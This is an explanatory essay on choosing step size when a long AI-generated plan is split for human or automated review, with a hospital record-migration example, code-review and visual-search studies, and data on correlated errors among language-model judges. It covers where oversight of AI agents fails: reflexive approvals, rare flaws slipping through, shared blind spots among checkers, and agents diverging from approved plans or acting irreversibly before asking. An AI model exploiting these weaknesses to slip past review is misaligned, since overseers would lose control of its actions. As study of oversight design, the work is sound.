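# Choosing the granularity at which a long plan is split for review

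## What it means to split a plan for review

An AI system that takes on a large job usually writes a plan before it acts. A person or a second AI system can then review the plan and approve or reject it before any mistakes are carried out. Someone has to decide how to split a long plan into pieces for review, and the size of the pieces affects the chance that a flaw gets through. Smaller pieces are easier to judge than large ones, but there are more of them, and some mistakes are in how the pieces fit together.

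### Choosing among plans one could not have written

Splitting a plan for review matters a great deal in the open agency model, the researcher Eric Drexler's alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI. In the usual picture, a single powerful agent has its own goals, makes plans that nobody else may be able to read, and acts on them. Drexler separates these jobs. People supply a goal as a prompt, and several generative models propose different plans for reaching it. Other models criticize and compare the proposals. Specialized agents carry out the chosen plan a little at a time, while monitoring systems watch the results and guide revisions. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler has humans choose the plan, with competing AI systems advising them about problems and options.

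Those humans will often choose among plans they could not have written. Drexler thinks this can still work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares it to spaceflight, where spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything. He also accepts that the process behind a proposal may stay opaque, so long as people can interpret the proposal itself. Someone therefore has to read the plan in detail, because picking one plan out of a thousand conveys only about ten bits of information about what the chooser wants (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), far too little to rule out all the ways a plan with hundreds of actions can go wrong.

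Reviewing a whole plan at once is demanding. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that an approver has to judge each decision point as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, follow the multi-step plan, move between scattered sources, and keep in mind the agent's goals, present state and earlier actions. Their position paper does not measure how this load grows with the length of a plan, but it seems unlikely to get lighter as a plan goes from ten actions to several hundred.

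The obvious remedy, approving actions one by one, is hard to apply when there are many of them. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma: users click "approve" by reflex if there are too many prompts, but an agent can do irreversible damage if there are too few. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that time pressure also degrades reviews.

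Automatic rules can reduce the number of prompts by blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones and leaving the rest to a person. But rules that check one action at a time miss the combined effect of several. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to an outcome that is not permissible.

### A plan of 240 actions

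For example, a hospital might be replacing its electronic record system. An AI system has written a plan to move the patients' records to the new system, and a reviewer must decide whether the work may start. The early actions back up the old records and set up the new system. The middle ones copy laboratory results, imaging reports, notes, medication lists and allergies. The last ones make the old system read-only and switch the staff to the new one.

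The plan is invented and small. A real transition involves tens of thousands of configuration decisions or more, according to *Electronic Health Record Transitions* (Bates and Ratwani, 2023). Even for a clinic with 11 physicians, *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic* (Moloney and Sundareswaran, 2026) lists new workflows and staff training in addition to the expected tasks of extracting, mapping and validating the data.

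An *elementary action* is the smallest unit into which the plan could be split, and L is the number of these actions. Here L = 240, and each elementary action is one command or one setting. The idea is common, but the terms vary. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls an action that cannot be divided further, such as one click on a button or one typed command, an "atomic agent step". Counting the hospital's plan in mouse clicks would give a much larger L, so the unit has to stay the same when comparing different ways of splitting the plan.

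A *step*, as the word is used from here on, is something else: a group of s elementary actions that the reviewer judges as one item, with one verdict. A plan cut into equal steps has n = L/s of them. *Granularity* is the size of the steps. Fine granularity means small s and many steps, and coarse granularity means large s and few steps. Four ways of cutting the hospital's plan look like this:

| Steps (n) | Actions per step (s) | What the reviewer has in view for one verdict |
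|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | The entire plan, from the first backup to the day the staff switch over |
| 15 | 16 | One stage, such as actions 97–112, which move the medication lists |
| 40 | 6 | Part of a stage, such as actions 97–102, which export the lists, convert the drug codes and set default doses |
| 240 | 1 | One command or setting, such as action 101, the default dosing frequency of one opioid |

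Splitting a plan into equal steps can put parts of two different tasks in the same step. With 40 steps, for example, the nineteenth (actions 109–114) contains the last four actions on medication and the first two on allergies.

Now suppose the plan contains three flaws. One is in action 101, which sets the opioid's default dosing frequency too high. Bates and Ratwani report this error from a real institution and note that clinicians typically assume a suggested dose is right for the patient. Because the error is confined to one setting, a reviewer who knows the drug can recognize it at any of the four sizes, although it is one line among 240 when the whole plan is a single step.

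Another flaw involves two actions. Action 58 fills in the new system's directory of places that can receive orders but leaves out the hospital pharmacy. Action 104 sends every active prescription to the pharmacy in the directory. Neither looks wrong on its own, unless the reviewer of action 58 knows the full list of destinations. The two actions are three steps apart when the plan is split into 15 steps and eight apart when it is split into 40.

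This has also happened at one of Bates and Ratwani's institutions, which went live with the hospital pharmacy missing from its data dictionary. Misrouted orders can harm patients. *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a new record system that sent thousands of medical orders to a location where staff could not detect them. Clinical reviews attributed 149 patient harm events to the problem.

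The last flaw is spread across 60 of the 240 actions. Each one cuts the staff off from the records for five minutes. That adds up to five hours, but the hospital can work on paper for only four. This is a *spread flaw*, one made of many small contributions, none of which looks wrong alone.

### Dependencies and interfaces

The missing pharmacy causes harm through a *dependency*, where one action needs something that another produces, uses up or leaves unchanged. Action 104 needs the directory that action 58 produces. Several copying jobs may need the same disk space, which any one of them can use up. A final comparison of the old and new medication lists makes sense only if nobody edits the old lists after the export.

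The form of the data can matter as much as its presence. VA OIG's *Medication Management Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022) includes an allegation that medication lists at a hospital in Spokane, Washington, arrived in the new record as free text. A later action that checks coded entries for drug interactions would then have no entries to check, even if the text was correct.

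The *interface* of a step is the set of dependencies that cross its boundary. The reviewer must check these as well as the actions inside the step. For the medication stage (actions 97–112), the reviewer must check sixteen actions and also, for example, whether the directory contains the pharmacy and whether the old lists will stay as they were. Smaller steps each contain fewer actions to check, but more of the dependencies between actions cross a boundary, from none when the whole plan is one step to all of them when each action is its own step.

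### Misses, false alarms and assurance

The *reviewer* is the person or AI system that approves or rejects steps, and a *checker* is an automated reviewer. A *miss* is a flaw that the reviewer approves, and a *false alarm* is a sound step that the reviewer rejects. Both errors matter, because a reviewer who rejected every step would never miss a flaw but would prevent the hospital from getting its new system.

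*Assurance* is the justified probability that an approved plan contains no serious flaw. To be justified, the probability must be based on something known about the reviewer and the plan, not just a feeling of confidence. It is easier to calculate with U(s), the expected number of undetected flaws in a plan reviewed in steps of size s. If the planner repairs every flaw the reviewer finds and introduces no new ones, the probability that any flaw remains is at most U(s), because each plan with a remaining flaw contributes at least one flaw to the average. A U(s) of 0.05 therefore supports an assurance of at least 95 percent, while a U(s) of 2 gives no useful bound, since a probability can never exceed 1.

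This kind of assurance applies to the plan, and an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and count this as one of the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

### Size, detail and timing

People who talk about "high-level" and "low-level" review often treat three choices as one: how large to make each step, how fully to describe it, and when to show it to the reviewer.

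The *level of detail* is how fully a step is described, and it can vary while the size of the step stays fixed. If a full description takes 40 words per action, the whole plan takes 9,600 words and a step of sixteen actions takes 640. Someone could also summarize that step in 40 words, with a summary that begins "Export the medication lists, convert the codes, set default doses, load the lists into the new system and send active prescriptions to the pharmacy." The summary is as short as the full description of one elementary action and may feel just as easy to approve, but a reviewer who approves it has approved all sixteen actions, including an opioid setting that the summary omits.

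No way of splitting the plan fixes this. Zhu and Cai say that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, meaning a value passed to a command. The hospital could split its plan into 240 steps and label action 101 "set default dosing frequency," and the reviewer still wouldn't see the wrong number. Conversely, the whole plan could be presented as one step with every number included, and the reviewer could then see the wrong number but might not notice it. Drexler's model helps only partly. The systems that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it as actions, but he says only "with caveats" that humans may be able to interpret it too.

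Timing is a separate choice. The hospital's reviewer could judge all 40 steps before any work starts, or judge each step just before it runs, with the results of earlier steps on screen. Waiting gives the reviewer better information, but less can be undone by then. Zhu and Cai observe that if the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks, the exchange is notification rather than control.

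Some systems time reviews without reference to the plan's steps. In the workflow of *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent reviews a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out and reviews its results before reporting them. One trigger for the later review is a configurable threshold of 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution.

Real products tend to change several of these things together. In Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the agent shows its whole plan at the start, and the user can edit and approve it before anything happens, instead of approving each action as it comes up. Anthropic says this shifts review from individual steps to the overall strategy, where it finds that users most want to exercise judgment. That may well be a better use of their attention. But Plan Mode makes the steps larger and the review earlier, and it probably makes the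 description less detailed too, since an agent can rarely write out every command before it has seen the results of the first few. If users of Plan Mode caught more flaws, or fewer, that alone wouldn't show whether the size of the steps was responsible.

### The trade-off

A fair comparison of step sizes should therefore keep the reviewer, the level of detail, the moment of review and the total time the same. A reviewer with four hours for the hospital's plan can spend them all on one verdict, or spend 16 minutes on each of 15 verdicts, six minutes on each of 40, or one minute on each of 240.

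A reviewer who spends a minute looking only at action 101 will probably notice the dosing error. The same reviewer could easily overlook the missing pharmacy and the five-hour outage, because the relevant actions never appear on the screen together. Reviewing each action separately also gives the reviewer 240 chances to make a mistake or stop paying attention. A reviewer who sees the whole plan at once has all the evidence for all three flaws, but has to hold 240 actions in mind to use it.

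The step size that gives the most assurance may be intermediate, or it may be one of the extremes. Reviewing the whole plan at once might be best if the reviewer judges long steps almost as well as short ones, while reviewing one action at a time might be safest if the actions hardly depend on one another.

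## How reviewers' accuracy changes with the size of a step

Much of the evidence on review size comes from software, where programmers check one another's work before adding it to a shared code base. They usually review one *pull request* at a time, which is a bundle of changed lines that one person submits and another approves or sends back. A pull request is therefore a lot like a step in a plan. The best evidence on what happens when judgements become small and numerous comes from psychological studies of visual search, in which people look through one picture after another for a target.

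### Why large steps hide flaws

A reviewer has to check each action in a step and how the actions affect one another. A step of s actions contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for six actions, 120 for 16 and 28,680 for the hospital's whole plan. In most pairs the actions don't affect each other, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which pairs matter.

People do this kind of comparison in working memory, the short-term store they use while processing information, which holds a limited number of items. They get around the limit by *chunking*, or combining several items into one. A reviewer might remember actions 97–102 as "get the medication lists ready to load," which takes up less memory but leaves out the opioid's dosing frequency.

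Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, measured how much accuracy people lose on large changes. Fifty people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change to the code of a text editor and then two large ones. They saw 31 lines with three flaws in the small change, and 490 lines with nine flaws and 233 lines with ten in the large ones. They found 59 percent of the flaws in the small change and 35 percent of those in the large ones.

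The flaws in the large changes might have been harder to find, so Baum and colleagues also compared a single type of mistake, a function call with two inputs in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76 percent of the time in the small change. The 490-line change contained two such mistakes, and reviewers caught them 38 and 32 percent of the time. Reviewers missed this type of mistake about 2.7 times as often in the larger change, which was about sixteen times as long.

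Working memory explains only part of this. Forty-five of the reviewers took a memory test that required remembering letters while doing arithmetic. Those with higher scores found somewhat more of the flaws that require combining several parts of the code (a rank correlation of 0.24), but they had no advantage on flaws visible in one place (−0.01). By analogy, a good memory should help a reviewer notice the hospital's missing pharmacy but not the wrong opioid setting. If overloaded memory caused the drop in accuracy on large changes, reviewers with low scores should also have had a bigger drop, but Baum and colleagues found no significant evidence of this.

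The reviewers also hurried through the larger changes. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on the small change, or about 16 seconds per line, and 24 minutes on the 490-line change, or about three seconds per line. Some of the difference is reasonable because much of the 490-line change was moved code, but reviewers also spent only about seven seconds per line on the 233-line change. Time spent was the best predictor of how many flaws a reviewer found, with roughly one more flaw for every 15 minutes.

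People who review a small change at their own pace miss less of what is in it. They might not miss less if someone split the same work into smaller pieces without giving them more time in total. The order of the reviews also adds some doubt, because the small change always came first, when people were fresh but did not yet know the code.

Records of real reviews are even harder to interpret. Baum and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Raz and Yaung of design inspections in industry, which found that reviewers detected flaws better when their workloads were smaller. They also cite a 2014 analysis by Rigby and colleagues of open-source projects, in which reviewers found more flaws in larger changes. Baum and colleagues suspect that this result combines two opposing effects: larger changes contain more flaws, and reviewers find a smaller share of them. Researchers can't separate these effects using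 ordinary records, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed.

### One change, shown whole or in two parts

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by splitting a fixed piece of work. Their 28 reviewers were 12 professional developers, six doctoral students and ten master's students. They first learned the code of a simple arcade game by adding features to it, then reviewed a change of about 100 lines across seven files, with three planted flaws.

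The change did two unrelated jobs. It gave one of the game's enemies a new behavior, and it moved code that all the enemies used into one place. Half of the reviewers, assigned at random, received both jobs in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each. Reviewers in both groups could look up the rest of the game's code and had no time limit.

| Result | One pull request (14 reviewers) | Two pull requests (14 reviewers) | p |
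|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, all reviewers together | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |
| Median time from first flaw found to second | 3 min 42 s | 6 min 15 s | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms would be surprising in that case.

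Each group had 14 reviewers looking for three flaws, which gave it 42 chances to find a flaw. The group that saw the whole change succeeded in 48 percent of them, and the group that saw it in two parts succeeded in 40 percent. Given how much individual scores varied, the true effect of splitting could plausibly be anything from a gain of 12 percentage points to a loss of 26. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from this particular split, but not a modest benefit or a fairly serious harm.

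If misses rise smoothly with size at the rate Baum and colleagues observed for the text editor, halving a change should lower them by about a fifth. For the arcade game, that would be a gain of about 12 points, at the edge of the plausible range. Reviewing time might explain the gap. The two groups in the arcade-game experiment took about equally long in total, whereas the text-editor reviewers spent more than five times as long on each line of the small change as on each line of the 490-line change. Much of the advantage of small steps may come from the extra time people choose to spend on them, but two experiments with different code and different reviewers can't establish this.

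An experiment with only two parts also provides little evidence about accuracy at other step sizes. It compares steps of roughly 100 and 50 lines, while the hospital has to choose a step size between 240 actions and one. The cut was in the easiest possible place, between two unrelated jobs, whereas a cut through the middle of the medication stage would separate actions that depend on one another.

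The result for false alarms is the clearest, though it is based on seven remarks, and di Biase and colleagues did not correct for running several tests. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the whole change complained that a variable was never used, when it controlled how many times a loop ran. Based on screen recordings, they thought that reviewers with the smaller pull requests looked up more of the surrounding code before commenting, which would prevent such mistakes.

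Greater reluctance to object could also explain why people with two pull requests raised fewer false alarms and found fewer real flaws. But they also made 19 suggestions for improvement, against seven from the other group, which one would not expect from reluctant reviewers.

### Lapses and lost context

Large steps are not the only cause of misses, because people also miss targets that are in plain view. In *Errors in visual search* (2024), Li, Hulleman and Wolfe asked students to look for a T among Ls, with 18 or 36 letters in total. The T was easy to see and stayed on the screen until the student answered, yet people routinely miss 5 to 10 percent of targets in searches like this.

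Li and colleagues tested whether certain arrangements of letters caused the misses by showing each student 300 displays twice, in a mixed order. A student who misses 10 percent of targets because some displays are difficult will tend to miss the same ones again, and so will miss about 10 percent of targets twice. If the misses are random, the student will miss only about 1 percent twice (10 percent of 10 percent). The results almost exactly matched the prediction for random misses.

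A reviewer's *lapse rate* is the chance of randomly missing a visible flaw that the reviewer knows to look for. It limits how far smaller steps can reduce misses. But it does not by itself make small steps worse than large ones, because the reviewer judges the opioid setting once whether the plan has 15 steps or 240. Nearly all the extra verdicts are on sound steps, where a lapse can only cause a false alarm.

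The 5 to 10 percent figure may not apply to plans. Someone judging a single action has less to look through than someone searching 18 letters, but a wrong dose is harder to recognize than the letter T. Some misses will also not be random, because a reviewer who doesn't know the drug will approve action 101 every time.

Small steps also give reviewers less context. In the text-editor experiment, the small change contained both the call with its inputs in the wrong order and the definition that gave the right order. If Baum and colleagues had shown each part as a separate step, neither would have looked wrong, and reviewers would have had to remember or look up the other part to notice the error.

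Reviewers need time to look up the context of each step. In the arcade-game experiment, reviewers with two pull requests took longer to get from one flaw to the next, which di Biase and colleagues attribute to the effort of switching. Only six people in each group found a second flaw, so the difference could be chance. Even a short delay per step adds up, however. If the hospital's reviewer needs 20 seconds to pick up the context of each step, this takes five minutes of a four-hour review with 15 steps, 13 minutes with 40 steps and 80 minutes with 240 steps.

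Showing some of the context next to a step may help. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 48 participants a tool that showed the history of a code change, such as the author's experience and the number of earlier bugs in the file. People with the tool found significantly more flaws. For the hospital, the equivalent might be to keep action 101 as a single step and add a note beside it that staff have had to correct several default doses in the past.

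### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

Splitting a plan more finely also makes flaws rarer among the steps. Suppose the plan has three flaws, each confined to one action. They affect at most 20 percent of the steps if the plan is split into 15, at most 7.5 percent if it is split into 40, and 1.25 percent if each of the 240 actions is its own step. A reviewer who approves one action at a time will see a long run of sound steps.

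People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In an influential experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that other experiments with untrained people have produced miss rates of 40 percent or more when at most 10 percent of pictures had a target. Flaws are already that rare when the hospital's plan has 40 steps.

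The effect extends to experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammography specialists read the same cancer cases in two settings. They missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12 percent when cancers were common, according to the summary in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

The rarity of targets mostly changes how much evidence people want before they report one. For example, suppose a reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for sound steps and 2 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the reviewer rejects every step with a suspicion above 1, they miss 16 percent of flawed steps and wrongly reject 16 percent of sound ones. If the reviewer gets used to sound steps and raises the threshold to 1.5, misses rise to 31 percent and wrong rejections fall to 7 percent, even though the reviewer can tell sound steps from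 flawed ones as well as before.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while their ability to distinguish targets from everything else did not change significantly. The 1.80 may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which could mean that studies with weak results went unpublished.

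The shift was larger when the difference in prevalence was larger, by about 0.054 standard deviations per percentage point. If that rate holds, going from 40 steps to 240 would raise the threshold by 0.34 standard deviations (6.25 points × 0.054), and going from 15 to 240 would raise it by about 1.0. These figures are rough because the studies compared conditions 25 to 48 points apart, which are larger differences than the ones here.

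Feedback may matter even more, since Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Someone who approves a plan seldom finds out so quickly. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items into categories shifted the opposite way, counting more things as members of a category as it became rarer. A plan reviewer who did this would start to reject harmless steps. The low-prevalence effect could therefore be weaker in plan review than in the laboratory, though the mammography result is a reason not to dismiss it.

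Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how often each kind of flaw appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer of hospital plans may see a wrong dose fairly often and a missing pharmacy once in a career. The 92 percent figure is also a useful corrective to the laboratory results, since it suggests that people can do well on targets that appear only slightly more than 1 percent of the time.

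People miss rare targets partly because they search quickly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there when targets are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people catch many of these mistakes if they can change their last answer. A review tool could easily let reviewers do this.

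Other remedies have been less successful. Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection of rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms. The equivalent in plan review would be to plant known flaws in a few batches of steps and tell the reviewer the results.

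### When approval becomes a habit

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Repetition alone does not always dull attention, so 240 approvals in a row will not necessarily do so. The students who searched for a T made 600 judgements each, and Li and colleagues found that they missed fewer targets when they saw the displays again. But half of those displays contained a target, and a reviewer who almost always approves has much less reason to keep looking.

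The best data on reviewers with a growing number of approvals to make come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

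The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention and to have approved other pull requests less carefully.

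There are other explanations. Automated reviewers covered about 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent later, so people may have sensibly left some of the checking to them. A person can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects.

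The developers were also producing more work in total, and the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, but the hospital's reviewer would have the same 240 actions to check however the plan was split. The study is therefore better evidence about overloaded reviewers than about small steps. It becomes relevant to step size if each additional verdict adds work of its own, such as the 20 seconds spent on context in the earlier example.

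People also skip reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. The rate was lowest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators," at under 30 percent, down from about 50 percent in early 2024. These figures record only whether a review took place, but they matter for any plan that asks for hundreds of approvals, because people who calculate assurance usually assume that the reviewer looks at every step.

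### The curve of misses against step size

These effects can go into one formula. Let m(s) be the probability that a reviewer misses a flaw inside a step of s actions. The reviewer catches the flaw only by avoiding a lapse, finding the flaw among the other actions, and recognizing and reporting it despite missing context, rarity and habit. If these are independent, which is a simplification, then

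m(s) = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − a(s))(1 − b(s)).

Here ℓ is the lapse rate, a(s) is the chance that the reviewer misses the flaw because the step is large, and b(s) is the chance that the reviewer misses it because the steps are small and numerous. As s grows, a(s) rises and b(s) falls.

The following numbers are invented, with a lapse rate of 5 percent. The last column shows what would happen if lapses were the only disadvantage of small steps.

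| Actions per step (s) | a(s) | b(s) | Misses, m(s) | Misses if b(s) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 24% | 5% |
| 6 | 4% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 16 | 11% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| 240 | 60% | 0% | 62% | 62% |

In the last column, the miss rate falls to the lapse rate as the steps shrink. With the invented values of b(s), it falls and then rises again, and is similar for steps of six and 16 actions. In both versions, reviewing the whole plan at once is much worse for a flaw of this kind.

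The experiments support the curve better for large steps than for small ones. Reviewers missed more in large changes, even if haste was partly responsible. The values of b(s) for very small steps depend on studies of letter, tumor and luggage searches, and on data from an overloaded software company. b(s) might be close to zero in a hospital where reviewers have good notes on context and can go back to earlier steps, and well above 20 percent in one that sends 240 prompts to a busy administrator.

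The formula also leaves out every flaw that spans more than one step, such as the missing pharmacy when the plan has 40 steps.

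## How verdicts on separate steps combine into a verdict on the plan

A reviewer who judges a plan in steps has to combine the separate verdicts into one decision. The usual rule is to approve the plan only if every step passes. A reviewer of 240 steps could make a mistake on any of them, but a mistake on a given step is much less likely than a mistake about the whole plan.

### When splitting makes no difference

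Suppose undetected flaws occur randomly and independently in a reviewed plan, with an average of λ per elementary action. A step of s actions then has λs undetected flaws on average. The probability that the step has none is e^(−λs), so the probability that it has at least one is 1 − e^(−λs).

The plan is clean only if all L/s of its steps are clean. If the steps are independent, the *product rule* applies, which means multiplying their probabilities:

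(e^(−λs))^(L/s) = e^(−λL).

The step size s cancels out because splitting the plan more finely makes each step safer but adds steps, and the two effects balance exactly.

For example, suppose the hospital's plan has three flaws on average and the reviewer misses 20 percent of them at any step size. That leaves an average of 0.6 undetected flaws in 240 actions, so λ = 0.0025. At least one flaw passes in 0.25 percent of one-action steps, 1.5 percent of six-action steps and 3.9 percent of 16-action steps. If the reviewer judges the whole plan as a single step, at least one flaw passes 45 percent of the time. Multiplying the chances that each step is clean gives a 55 percent chance of a clean plan in all four cases.

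The balance depends on the miss rate staying the same. If the planner makes φ flaws per action and the reviewer misses a share m(s) of them, then λ = φm(s), and the chance of a clean plan is e^(−φLm(s)). The table compares a constant miss rate with two invented alternatives, in which the miss rate either doubles or halves each time the step size quadruples.

| Actions per step (s) | Constant miss rate: misses / clean plans | Rising miss rate: misses / clean plans | Falling miss rate: misses / clean plans |
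|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% / 55% | 5% / 86% | 80% / 9% |
| 6 | 20% / 55% | 12% / 69% | 33% / 38% |
| 16 | 20% / 55% | 20% / 55% | 20% / 55% |
| 240 | 20% / 55% | 77% / 10% | 5% / 86% |

Splitting a plan into smaller steps therefore lowers the expected number of undetected flaws only if reviewers miss a larger share of the flaws in long steps, as the programmers in the text-editor experiment did. If reviewers miss the same share at every length, a step twice as long will have twice as many undetected flaws on average, but the plan will have half as many steps, so the expected total stays the same.

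A common mistake is to keep the error rate per verdict fixed while changing the number of verdicts. A reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time about six-action steps will probably do better on single actions. If the rate is held at 95 percent, the chance of being right 240 times in a row is about five in a million, which would seem to rule out fine splitting. This calculation also treats false alarms as if they were misses.

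### How false alarms add up

When every step must pass, one false alarm stops a sound plan. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a plan with n steps is 1 − 0.99^n. That is 1 percent when the whole plan is one step, 14 percent with 15 steps, 33 percent with 40 and 91 percent with 240.

Smaller steps can also leave the plan's overall false-alarm rate unchanged, but only if the rate per step falls in proportion to step size. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1 percent of six-action steps would have to wrongly reject only 0.17 percent of single actions to keep the chance of wrongly rejecting the plan at 33 percent. That may be realistic when a single action is easy to understand, but it is less likely when the reason for the action is in another step.

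The reviewer could also cut wrong rejections of sound steps to 0.17 percent by demanding more evidence before objecting, but would then miss more flawed steps. In the earlier example, where suspicion averages 0 for sound steps and 2 for flawed ones, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps misses 63 percent of flawed ones, and one who wrongly rejects 0.17 percent misses 82 percent. To keep misses at 63 percent, the reviewer would have to tell sound steps from flawed ones better, with averages 2.6 apart instead of 2. Single actions may well be that much easier to judge, but this would need testing.

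How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the reviewer wrongly rejects an average of 2.4 steps in a sound 240-step plan. If the planner only has to explain each rejected step, this is a small nuisance. If any rejection sends the whole plan back, about nine in ten sound plans will be returned, and the hospital will soon look for ways to bypass the reviewer.

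Having a second reviewer check each rejected step takes little extra work and reduces false alarms. If the second reviewer also rejects 1 percent of sound steps, independently of the first, both will reject the same sound step only once in 10,000. The chance of stopping a sound plan with 240 steps then falls from 91 to 2.4 percent. But a real flaw now stops the plan only if both reviewers recognize it. If each independently misses 20 percent of flaws, they stop only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8).

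### One reviewer, one blind spot

All of these calculations assume that review errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same person reviews every step. A planner might confuse milligrams with micrograms in six drug settings, each in a different step. A reviewer who catches one will go back and check the others. If the reviewer misses each setting 20 percent of the time, independently, the chance of missing all six is 0.2^6, or about one in 16,000. But the 20 percent might mean that one reviewer in five doesn't know the right unit for the drug and so misses all six. The chance that the mistake survives is then 20 percent, and splitting the plan into smaller steps doesn't reduce it.

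Correlation can also make the product rule too pessimistic. In the example with an average of 0.6 undetected flaws per plan, independent errors leave 55 percent of plans clean. If the flaws instead all come from a blind spot that affects one plan in ten, with an average of six undetected flaws in each affected plan, 90 percent of plans are clean. The expected number of undetected flaws, U(s), is 0.6 in both cases, because expected values add whether or not the errors are independent. This makes U(s) a safer basis for comparing step sizes than a product of probabilities.

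More reviewers help if they have different blind spots, but two recent studies suggest that automated checkers often share them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

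Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the panel contains about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/r, or 2.6. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But allowing for how much people disagreed explained only 7 percent of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy on these questions.

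Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. These models come from three different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Suppose two checkers each miss 8 percent of flaws. They would both miss the same flaw 0.6 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but almost 5 percent of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

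Adding weaker models can make a panel more diverse without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies. They caution that effective votes measure independent information and do not predict how accurate a majority will be. Both studies concern several judges of one item, so neither directly estimates how one checker's errors are correlated across the steps of a plan.

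### Voting on the steps or on the plan

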